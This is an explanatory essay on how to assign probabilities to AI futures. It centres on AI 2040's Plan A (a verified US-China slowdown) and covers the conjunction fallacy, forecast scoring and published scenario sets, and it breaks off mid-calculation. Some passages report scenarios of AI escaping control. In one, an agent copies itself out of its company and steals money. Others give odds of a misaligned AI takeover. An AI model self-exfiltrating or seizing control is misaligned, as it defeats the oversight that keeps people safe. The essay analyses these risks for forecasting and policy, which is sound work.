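# Assigning probabilities to AI scenarios, and stating confidence in one that needs unprecedented coordination

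## What it means to give a scenario a probability

A scenario describes a course of events. Military staffs, companies and governments have long written scenarios to prepare for futures they could not predict. Researchers now write them about artificial intelligence, describing what systems companies might build over the next decade, how governments might respond, and who might end up in control. Some of these scenarios end well only because rival states or companies jointly show restraint. These coordination scenarios are hard to assess because that restraint has few or no close precedents.

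A detailed recent example is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and each can check that the other complies. Superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at every mental task) then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The authors recommend this course, which they call Plan A, but say they are not predicting it. They still give it a probability, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, report as 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it".

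It is consistent to urge a course on governments, expect them not to take it, and publish the odds. A doctor may advise a heavy smoker to stop while doubting that the patient will. The advice is still sound because it rests on what happens to people who stop. The doctor's doubt matters for other decisions, such as how soon to schedule the next scan. Likewise, a low probability for Plan A doesn't undermine the recommendation, and it helps anyone planning for the 2030s decide how much to invest in the alternatives. It is harder to say what the 5 to 20 percent refers to.

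What a scenario's probability means depends in part on what the scenario is for. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, was a forecast. It aimed for predictive accuracy and said it was not recommending what it described. Readers can fairly ask how likely such a story is, and later judge whether it was right. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, offers its AI scenarios as explorations of plausible paths and the decisions along them. A probability for any one of these scenarios would be beside the point, and a better test is whether the set leaves out an important path.

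A recommendation can include predictions. Hamamoto (2026) notes in *What Is AI 2040?* that carrying out Plan A is a recommendation, while the effects of doing so are predictions. America's choice to make the offer is not a prediction. Scott Alexander, a blogger who did some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. So even a strong argument for China's reaction is no evidence about whether an American president would make the offer.

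### Probability as degree of belief

The probability of rolling a six can mean how often a die lands on six over many throws. A scenario for the 2030s can't be repeated like that, so its probability has to mean a degree of belief, which is how strongly a person expects an event, on a scale from 0 to 1, given what they know. Someone whose degree of belief in a US-China deal is 0.1 should think ten cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the two countries sign.

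*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) points out that people with different knowledge may properly give the same event different probabilities. Probability theory does require each person's own probabilities to be consistent, so someone who gives the deal a 10 percent chance must give a 90 percent chance that there will be no deal.

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. In symbols, P(safe | deal) = P(safe and deal) / P(deal). If a deal has a 10 percent chance, and a deal followed by a safe outcome has a 7 percent chance, the chance of safety given a deal is 70 percent. Conditional and unconditional probabilities can differ greatly, and an author can be confident about a conditional probability while thinking the condition itself unlikely.

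Degrees of belief are personal, but they can still be good or bad. One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster who gives 10 percent to each of fifty events is well calibrated at that level if about five of them happen. If fifteen happen, the estimates were too low.

Calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster can pass it by giving the average frequency every time. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. For one yes-or-no event, the score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Forecasters average the score over many events, and lower is better. A forecast of 10 percent scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does.

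A person also gets the best expected score by announcing their real degree of belief. If that belief is q, the expected score from announcing p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. If an author believes a deal has a 10 percent chance, announcing 10 percent gives an expected score of 0.09, announcing a hopeful 40 percent gives 0.18, and announcing zero gives 0.10.

None of this works very well for grading a forecast of Plan A, because the event will either happen or not, once, years from now. If the deal happens, an enthusiast who said 90 percent will score far better than a careful analyst who said 10, but one result isn't enough to distinguish judgement from luck. Readers have to rely on the forecaster's record on other questions, most of them shorter-term and more ordinary, and it is unclear how far that skill carries over.

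### Why a detailed story has a probability near zero

Every detail in a story rules out some futures. *AI 2040* runs year by year and is very specific. In Hamamoto's summary, China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, so that each side's computing power lies where the rival could seize or destroy it. If a story has fifty such details, each 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all of them come true is about half of one percent. Read literally, Plan A therefore has a probability very close to zero. The same is true of any other story told at that length, including the gloomy and realistic ones, so the literal probability is useless for comparing them.

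The AI Futures Project described *AI 2027* as one of many possible futures. It later explained that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The group has also run more than thirty role-playing exercises, all starting from the story's April 2027. According to its *About Us* page, most ended in superintelligence, the AI followed human intentions in some but not in others, and a few escalated to world war.

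Readers tend not to notice that a scenario becomes less probable as details are added. Tversky and Kahneman showed this by describing a woman named Linda to 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright; she studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students were asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first. In general, P(A and B) is never greater than P(B). Yet 85 percent of the students chose the second statement. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. In their explanation, people judge probability by how closely a description resembles their image of Linda,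 and adding feminism increases the resemblance.

The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case they made no mistake. To check, Tversky and Kahneman had 119 other students rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gave them no reason to read it that way, and 82 percent still rated the longer statement higher. When 60 students chose which statement they would bet on for ten dollars, 56 percent picked the longer one. The error was less common among students with statistical training, but 36 percent of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made it.

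A second experiment comes much closer to AI scenarios. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high, although the combination must be less likely. No analyst saw both versions, so none could notice the inconsistency. Readers of a published scenario are in much the same position because they see one detailed story and seldom a version with fewer details.

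Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a plausible cause raises the estimate because people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect is *given* the cause than how likely the two are together, and the conditional probability is higher. A reader of a coordination scenario can make the same mistake, moving from "if Washington made that offer, Beijing might well accept" to "that might well happen". They also warned that scenarios can make plans look more likely to succeed than they are. A success made of individually likely steps is easy to picture, while an equally probable failure seems remote because it can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely.

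Researchers dispute how deep the fallacy goes. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins reviews the debate in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* and thinks some of the criticism of Kahneman and Tversky's work is fair, but not the wish to tear down their findings. Tversky and Kahneman's own data give Gigerenzer's argument some support. They asked 147 students what percentage of surveyed men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65 percent of the students gave the second group the higher figure. The error rate fell to 25 percent when students were asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, and to 11 percent when they also had to say how many were over 55. Imagined futures are much harder to count than men in a survey, but it probably still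 helps a forecaster to imagine a hundred ways the next decade might go and ask in how many of them the two governments sign.

### From the story to a class of futures

A useful forecast therefore covers the wider class of futures that resemble the story in the respects that matter. For example, Plan A would still count as having happened if the data centres went to Kazakhstan instead of Mongolia. To give this class a probability, a forecaster needs an event definition, which states exactly what must happen, and by when, for the forecast to come true. One possible definition is that, by the end of 2030, the American and Chinese governments have both accepted an agreement that limits the training of frontier AI models and lets each inspect the other's data centres.

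"Something like it" does not meet that standard. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If both countries did so without ever signing an agreement, readers would disagree about whether that counted as Plan A, as they would about a pact that collapsed after eighteen months. Small differences in wording can also change the estimates. Hamamoto gives the authors' odds for Plan A as 3 to 15 percent, a little below the 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it. A broader event should have a higher probability, so the two ranges may be consistent. The authors may also have changed their minds. According to a Lawfare podcast notice, Kokotajlo has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, though adoption is a third event.

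The same problem affects "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a chart of published estimates, warns that the figures are not strictly comparable because they use different definitions of doom, time periods, and conditions.

Widening the class can make a forecast less useful. Tversky and Kahneman compare two forecasts of inflation, 6 to 9 percent and 3 to 12 percent. The second is more likely to be right, but the first may still be more useful to someone who has to act on it. With coordination scenarios, the danger is that the class grows to include deals that lack what made the story attractive. A joint declaration with no inspections would be far easier to get than Plan A, but it would give little reason to expect Plan A's results. An author who counts such a declaration towards the chance of a deal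 therefore cannot keep using the chance of safety worked out for the strict version.

### Four questions in one number

Even when the event is well defined, "the chance of the good scenario" can combine four questions. Will a government with the power to attempt the agreement make a serious offer? Will the parties reach an agreement? Will it last long enough to serve its purpose? If it does, will the outcome be good?

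The answers draw on different evidence. Whether a president makes the offer depends on American politics, and Plan A simply assumes it happens. Whether China accepts depends on its interests and on how well inspection works. Alexander judges durability by looking at arms control, where the START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The last question is mostly technical, and a good treaty does not settle it, because Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even given Plan A.

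A single figure doesn't show which of these steps the forecaster doubts. Two analysts might both give the whole chain 10 percent. One might think that a serious offer has a 12 percent chance and that the later steps would probably succeed if it were made. The other might think an offer is very likely but expect the talks or the treaty to fail. The first should then spend their time on persuading politicians, and the second on inspection technology and treaty design.

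Hamamoto made this kind of mistake in the first version of his article, where he gave 42 percent as the team's estimate of Plan A's chance of success. He later corrected it to say that the figure was one author's median estimate of the chance of a great future if governments attempt the plan from early 2029. The figure therefore assumes that governments will make the attempt, which is the part many people would doubt most.

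The chance of the good scenario is also different from the chance of a good future, since things might go well without a deal. The invented figures from before were a 10 percent chance of a deal and a 70 percent chance of safety given one. If the chance of safety without a deal is 30 percent, then the chance of getting both a deal and safety is 7 percent, while the total chance of safety is 0.07 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 34 percent. The case for a deal depends on the gap between 70 and 30 percent, which would be the same if the chance of a deal were 1 percent.

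A government can decide to attempt a deal, however, without being able to guarantee one. If a failed attempt would do harm, for example by exposing secrets or slowing only the more scrupulous side, the chance of failure is a reason against trying. Doubt about whether an attempt would work can therefore weaken the recommendation, although doubt about whether anyone will try does not.

### Degrees of "unprecedented"

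People often justify a very low probability by saying "it has never happened." This can mean at least three things: there is no case of any kind, there are cases but none at this scale, or every element has happened somewhere but never all of them together.

Plan A is unprecedented in three ways. Near the end of the story, as Alexander describes it, governments give AI systems the final say over such things as nuclear weapons, and nothing in history is even roughly like that. Tracking nearly all the world's advanced AI chips is new in its scale, since states have inspected one another's arsenals before. The central bargain is a new combination of elements that each have a precedent. Kokotajlo compares it with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, where a leading power restrained itself to get a deal, and with the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs worked together constantly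 while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. Neither case involved opening private companies' research to a rival's inspectors.

Where there is no earlier case of any kind, past frequencies give no guidance, and the lack of successes is evidence only if people have tried, as it would be after forty failed attempts. Where only the scale is new, a forecaster can start from the smaller cases and ask what changes with size. Where the combination is new, the forecaster has to judge whether the parts help or hinder one another. Kokotajlo argues that AI is far more dangerous to the country that owns it than nuclear weapons are. If leaders came to believe that, the novelty would give them a reason to sign that earlier negotiators never had.

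Any event is unprecedented if it is described in enough detail. No earlier treaty had the same signatories, subject and year as the next one will. How unprecedented a deal appears therefore also depends on how the forecaster defines the event, so one who includes the data centres in Mongolia in the definition will find no precedents.

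## How published AI scenarios assign probabilities, or decline to

Few published AI scenarios carry a percentage. The AI Futures Project presented *AI 2027* as its best guess and expressed its uncertainty mostly as a range of dates. The British government and CFG each wrote a set of contrasting scenarios and declined to rank them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts for their predictions, described three levels of AI progress by 2030 and asked a panel to divide 100 percent among them. How a group builds its scenarios limits what a probability for them could mean and affects how far they allow for cooperation between rival states.

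### One best guess with two endings

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* chronologically, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing one period at a time until the story ended. The team then scrapped that draft and rewrote it the same way. They drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they say they had no particular ending in mind. They arrived at the "race" ending, in which the leading American company presses on and humans lose control to its AI systems.

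They wrote the "slowdown" ending only after that, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. In it, the Americans hold back their most dangerous system on their own, and a deal with China comes later. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that this ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a rather difficult situation.

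The introduction gives neither ending a percentage. The team first wrote the race ending by asking what would happen next, then wrote the slowdown ending by asking how things could still go well. A reader who treats the two as equally likely is therefore probably more hopeful than the team.

The team were more explicit about speed. They considered the story much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, because until then they could extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI systems speed up AI research, which makes the trends harder to extend. During 2027, the AI in the story goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The team called this pace roughly their median guess and thought it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. At the slow end, the change would take until the end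 of 2031.

They also disagreed among themselves about dates. *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander's post announcing the scenario, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Even so, many readers took the year in the title as the forecast. In November 2025 the project added its note about the most likely year to the website "to prevent misunderstandings".

Early in 2026 the AI Futures team checked the story's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated the pace of progress on each measurable prediction, and overall it was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the best model scored 74.5 percent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85 percent. The team judged that most of the non-numerical predictions were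 on schedule.

At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the jump to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their personal forecasts were later still in some respects. Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Eli Lifland, a co-author with a strong forecasting record, put automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years after that.

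This kind of grading is rare and useful, but it measures only pace. The race and slowdown endings share one story until late 2027, so nothing that happened in 2025 is evidence for one over the other. We also cannot infer from a poor grade whether governments would cooperate if they had more time.

### Sets of scenarios without numbers

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five futures to test their policies against. The office built its first set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. They chose five factors that were important and uncertain, and described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gave 32 possible combinations. The office then compared each outcome with every other and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent, a technique called morphological analysis. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for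 the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office kept the framework, added job losses as a sixth factor and rewrote the stories.

The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely each of its scenarios is. It argues that deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, differs from risk and can't be resolved by calculating probabilities. The scenarios also leave out any UK government intervention, so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes.

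Global cooperation is one of the six factors, and the office scores it from 1 to 5 in each scenario. It scores 1 in Take-Off, where AI outperforms experts at virtually every mental task, and in Transformation Economy, where AI causes mass unemployment. It scores 2 in Open Frontier, where models are widely available and the world is split into American and Chinese spheres, and 3 in Slow Burn, where progress is slower and there is less disruption. It scores 5 only in Augmented Growth, the economic boom. Even in that scenario, safety standards are shared mainly among allies such as the EU and the Five Eyes countries, compliance with wider international rules is partial, and governments suspect one another of cheating.

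The ends of the scale mark the limits of what the office considers plausible for 2030. At the top, nations agree on shared standards for governing AI while strategic competition and the militarisation of AI continue. A verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China would go well beyond that. The office never says such a deal is improbable, but a reader could reasonably conclude that its experts either thought so or did not consider it.

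CFG's *The future of AI* gives more space to cooperation. CFG started with 25 factors and kept nine that it judged important for decisions and reasonably independent of one another. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 combinations, and discarded those that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It grouped the rest into about ten stories and revised them with 20 experts. The result was five scenarios with two endings each, chosen to be plausible, diverse and thought-provoking. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that lead to it.

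One of the nine questions is whether there will be a multilateral AI safety agreement. A yes answer requires at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, to establish a binding framework. The framework must restrict the development of AI models above some threshold, either everywhere or outside designated international companies. To make this a usable event definition, a forecaster would mainly need to add a date and specify the threshold.

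CFG then describes several ways cooperation could go. In its Diplomacy scenario, an AI agent called Nova copies itself out of its company's control in 2027 and steals about $140,000. The theft is small, but it frightens governments into talks. In 2029 Washington and Beijing agree to stop their companies releasing more capable models to the public, but let them keep developing such models internally. In one ending, researchers learn to detect deception in AI systems, and dozens of countries sign a treaty with licences and on-site inspections. In the other, nobody can be sure that hardware checks would catch secret work. In 2031 the American president approves a limited exception for scientific research, China copies it within days, and both militaries treat the exception as a race. In the separate Arms Race scenario, China proposes a pause on military AI in 2028, and the United States refuses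 because it has no reliable way to check compliance.

These stories help identify what an agreement would need. For example, a treaty that covers public releases but not internal development could leave the most dangerous work untouched. But the stories don't show how often such attempts would succeed.

Both groups made some judgments about likelihood, but they declined to compare the likelihoods of the futures they kept. Discarding a combination as implausible means treating its probability as close to zero. CFG, for example, discarded every future that combined an escalating US-China AI race with no automated AI research, calling that combination unrealistic. The British office renamed an earlier scenario, AI Disappoints, partly because it thought AI "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". It also expects global competition to continue.

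### The climate dispute

Climate researchers have argued for a quarter of a century about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published forty scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions to 2100. They differed in population, economic growth and technology, and none included new climate policies. The IPCC called them equally valid and assigned them no probabilities. A year later it used scenarios from this set to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

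Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *What Is "Dangerous" Climate Change?* (2001) to leaving scenarios without probabilities. Officials deciding how much to spend on avoiding 5.8°C of warming need to know how likely it is. If the experts won't tell them, Schneider argued, they will guess or listen to interested parties, who know less about the scenarios than the people who built them. He preferred the experts' probabilities, even though these would be subjective.

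Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had both worked on the IPCC scenarios, replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, and nobody can rerun the twenty-first century. Emissions depend on how societies choose to develop, which involves many interacting factors. They feared that giving probabilities would replace an admission of uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

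The argument about repetition does not work against Schneider, because he was asking for degrees of belief, which need no repeated trials. The argument about choice is better, because a government that asks how likely emissions are to fall is partly asking what it will do itself. Schneider's side can answer that a forecaster can give the probability of each outcome conditional on the government's decision. The IPCC had already made that possible by leaving new climate policies out of its scenarios.

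Choices are harder to set aside when forecasting a US-China deal, because the deal consists of them. A White House adviser has little use for a forecast of whether the White House will make an offer, but would like to know how likely China is to accept one. A European government controls neither decision, so it can use both probabilities. Whether it makes sense to assign a probability to a choice therefore depends on who is using the forecast.

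The worry about spurious expertise is also reasonable, because a figure such as 12 percent looks more exact than the thinking behind it, and people may stop preparing for anything with a low number. But experts can publish a range with their reasons, and readers can still form their own estimates if experts give none. In 2001 Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper gave the IPCC scenarios equal weight and calculated a 90 percent range of 1.7 to 4.9°C for warming. They stated the equal weighting openly, while most readers who weigh scenarios equally probably don't notice that they are making an assumption.

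The next generation of climate scenarios had a worse problem, because many studies called its highest pathway "business as usual", as if it were what would happen without new policies. Researchers had published the four pathways for greenhouse gases around 2011, naming them after how strongly the gases would be heating the planet in 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, came without a probability. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Emissions: The "Business as Usual" Story Is Misleading* (2020) that it was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. Reaching it would generally require coal use to grow fivefold by the end of the century. They urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one.

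Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 Tracks Cumulative CO2 Emissions* (2020). They found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 percent of the pathway's total, and argued that it remained useful for planning until mid-century. The match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the four pathways had not moved far apart by 2020, and it does little to show whether the world will burn five times as much coal in 2100.

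The climate record supports Schneider on how readers respond to scenarios published without probabilities. Readers still made their own assumptions about likelihood, with some giving every scenario the same weight and others treating a scenario's label as a forecast.

Readers can make the same mistakes with AI scenarios. A reader of CFG's set might notice that the treaty with licences is one ending in ten and give it a 10 percent chance. But CFG limited itself to ten endings to avoid overwhelming readers. If it had written three versions of the treaty ending, they would have been three of twelve endings, and the same reader would have put the chance at 25 percent, though the treaty would be no more likely. The British office also suggests that officials might prioritise actions that are useful in more than one scenario. This is sensible as a first check, but it makes an action's importance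 depend partly on how many similar scenarios the office wrote.

The best remaining argument for leaving out probabilities is that many uses of scenarios don't need them. A ministry can find out whether its plans would survive a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks, and decide to fix any weakness that is cheap to repair, without knowing how likely the wave is. But when repairs are expensive and the ministry can afford only some of them, it has to compare likelihoods, and an estimate improvised in a budget meeting is unlikely to be better than one from the people who studied the scenarios.

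### When probabilities can add up to 100 percent

Anyone who wants to add probabilities to a set of scenarios must first check that the set allows it. The probabilities have to add up to 1 if exactly one of the scenarios will come true:

P(S₁) + P(S₂) + … + P(Sₙ) = 1

Dividing a total probability of 1 among scenarios requires them to be mutually exclusive, so that no two can both happen, and exhaustive, so that at least one must. Otherwise, the correct probabilities can add up to more than 1 if the scenarios overlap, or less than 1 if they omit possible outcomes. The authors also have to set the definitions and the date before anyone knows the result, so that they can't adjust them to fit it.

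The British scenarios fail the first two tests. The office states that they are not mutually exclusive and expects the real future to contain elements of each. They are also far from exhaustive, because six factors scored from 1 to 5 allow 15,625 (5⁶) combinations, and the five scenarios cover only five of them. A probability for Augmented Growth would therefore apply to only one of many possible futures.

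The office's three technological trajectories, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off by 2030, would be easier to assign probabilities to. A forecaster could divide 100 percent among them after deciding how to classify borderline cases, such as an AI that outperforms people at about half of mental tasks.

Early in its work, CFG had a set of scenarios suitable for assigning probabilities. Once its nine questions have precise definitions and a date, exactly one of the 512 combinations of answers must come true. Later editing left gaps in the set. CFG dropped the possibility that powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, do not lead to large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is a good reason to leave out a story, but it means the probabilities of the remaining stories can't add up to 100 percent.

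A simple fix is to add "none of these" to the list, although people tend to give such a category too little probability. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. When they removed several major causes from the diagram, participants moved only a small part of the missing probability to "all other problems", when they should have moved all of it. Readers of a vivid set of AI scenarios will probably make the same mistake.

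*AI 2027* has two endings that branch from a particular situation in late 2027, which the world may never reach if AI progresses more slowly. If the team gave the race ending a 70 percent chance and the slowdown ending 30 percent, those probabilities would be conditional on reaching that situation. A reader would also need the probability of reaching it and a list of other possible outcomes from there.

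AI Futures' grading of its predictions shows why definitions should be settled before grading begins. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 1.04 times as fast as the team's 2025 model implied, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve the team published, which contained an error. The overall grade also depends on the method of averaging. AI Futures averaged by category and got about 65 percent, whereas the mean over individual predictions was 75 percent and the median was 84 percent. Averaging by category was reasonable because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. But the team explained that choice when it published the grades, and a critic could have chosen a different method.

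Ambiguous wording can also make a prediction hard to judge. The story predicted that there would be no more AI behaviour in 2025 as extreme as some earlier incidents, and a footnote excluded anything that users had prompted. Then xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The team could not decide whether this counted, because it was partly a response to users and partly the chatbot's own behaviour. Predictions about an agreement between governments would raise many more borderline cases.

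### Asking a panel to divide the probability

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to meet these conditions with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer.

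Respondents predict what percentage of LEAP panellists will choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as "best matching" the general level of progress, rather than directly estimating how likely each scenario is. This makes the set exhaustive, because one of the three must always be the closest, and the institute can check the result by polling the panel. The drawback is that extreme futures fall into the outer categories. If AI progress stopped altogether, "slow" would be the closest match, even though the slow scenario includes considerable progress.

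According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to choose rapid progress and 28 percent to choose slow, which leaves 49 percent for moderate. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, had described the 28 percent as the chance of a slow-progress scenario. A commenter pointed out that it should at least have described the figure as the chance that this scenario would be the *best match*, and the institute agreed to correct it.

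The probability of a scenario also differs from the share of people who will choose it. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will fall exactly between slow and moderate. She expects the panel to split evenly, so she answers 50 percent for each. Another expert thinks that progress will be either clearly slow or clearly moderate, with equal probability. He also answers 50 percent for each, so their answers don't show that he is much less certain about the future than she is.

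Averaging also hides whether experts are individually unsure or disagree with each other. A figure of 23 percent for rapid progress could come from many people who are unsure, or from a few who are nearly certain and a majority who dismiss the idea. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all LEAP questions, about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from individual experts' uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts.

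For *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel when rapid progress would arrive and when artificial general intelligence would. For the first time, it asked for updated answers to a question from its first survey in 2025, about AI's effect on human society by 2040.

The three-way question has a more basic limit for coordination scenarios, because its options describe what AI can do but not why. If the United States and China agreed on a verified slowdown in 2028 and kept to it, panellists in 2030 would probably choose "slow progress". They would choose the same if investment dried up or the technology reached its limits. Any chance the experts gave to a deal is included in the 28 percent and cannot be separated from the rest.

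## AI 2040: Plan A and the odds its authors give it

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project gave odds for a US-China slowdown and for the main things governments and companies might do instead. Thomas Larsen started the scenario and had the final say, and he wrote it with Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Five of the six estimated how likely each plan is, and Lifland also estimated how well each would turn out. Readers can use both sets of estimates to calculate roughly how much an unlikely deal adds to the chance of a good future.

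### The deal and the alternatives

In Hamamoto's summary of the story, AI becomes the biggest issue of the 2028 election. In 2029 the president proposes a joint slowdown to China, and China accepts. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other's facilities. Companies stop training new models but keep running existing ones. Most other countries join by the end of the year. Research restarts in 2030, more slowly and almost entirely in public. By 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and governments hold it there while researchers look for reliable ways to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2040 regulators loosen the limits, and a careful advance to superintelligence begins.

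The team also wrote shorter stories about other choices in 2029. In Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI programme to widen its own lead, then spends the extra time on safety. In Plan C, the leading American company gives up part of its lead to work on safety, slowing down by at least a month. In Plan C+, the American government uses domestic regulation to bring about a slightly longer slowdown of at least two months. In Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed and spend a small share of their resources, at least 1 percent, on safety. In Plan S, governments halt frontier development indefinitely.

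In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from late July 2026, Kokotajlo says that the D in Plan D stands for "do nothing" or "default". In the stories for Plans B, C and D, he says, the two governments negotiate but reach no deal because the United States won't let China check whether Americans are complying, which China finds unacceptable.

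The plans differ most in how much time they leave for safety work. Lifland estimates that going from AI that can do all coding to AI that could take over would take about six years under Plan A and one year under Plan D. He expects a million researcher-years of safety work under Plan A and 200 under Plan D.

### Who estimated which figures

Lifland compares the plans in a supplement to the scenario, *Comparing Possible Plans*. Hamamoto, who went back over the supplements in October 2026, gives these figures from it:

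| Plan | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover (Lifland) | Chance of a great future (Lifland) | Chance that the plan happens (five authors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends its lead | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: indefinite halt | none given | none given | part of "Other" |

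In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals that people did not intend seize control. Lifland's two columns are conditional probabilities, which assume that someone attempts the plan from early 2029. Each figure is his median across the different ways of carrying it out. The last column is unconditional and gives the lowest and highest odds that Lifland, Kokotajlo, Larsen, Dean and Greenblatt assign to the plan happening. For Plan A, those odds range from 3 to 15 percent, and the 72 percent is Lifland's estimate of how safe the plan would be if someone attempted it.

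Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His colleagues view Plan A similarly, and individually estimate a 70 to 81 percent chance of avoiding a takeover under it. They disagree far more about the race, where the estimates range from Kokotajlo's 10 percent to Greenblatt's 55 percent, though these rest on somewhat looser assumptions than those in Lifland's own column. All five think the race is the most likely plan. Larsen gives it a 50 percent chance, Kokotajlo and Dean 30, Greenblatt 28 and Lifland 25.

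Avoiding a takeover is not enough for a great future, because a president or chief executive might use obedient AI systems to become a dictator, or the race might end in a world war. If a great future requires avoiding a takeover, Lifland's figures imply a 58 percent chance of a great future once Plan A has avoided one (42 divided by 72), compared with 40 percent for the race. Most of Plan A's advantage in his estimates therefore comes from preventing a takeover, and the rest from what happens afterwards.

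### Working out the overall chance

The law of total probability combines the columns. If exactly one plan will happen, the overall chance of avoiding a takeover is the chance of each plan multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover under it, added up over all the plans:

P(avoid) = P(A) × P(avoid | A) + P(B) × P(avoid | B) + … + P(Other) × P(avoid | Other)

Suppose a forecaster gives Plan A 8 percent, Plan B 10, Plans C+ and C 15 each, and the race 32, which leaves 20 percent for everything else. These odds are invented, but they all lie within the authors' ranges. With Lifland's conditional estimates, the five named plans contribute:

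0.08 × 0.72 + 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.45 + 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.32 × 0.25 ≈ 0.315

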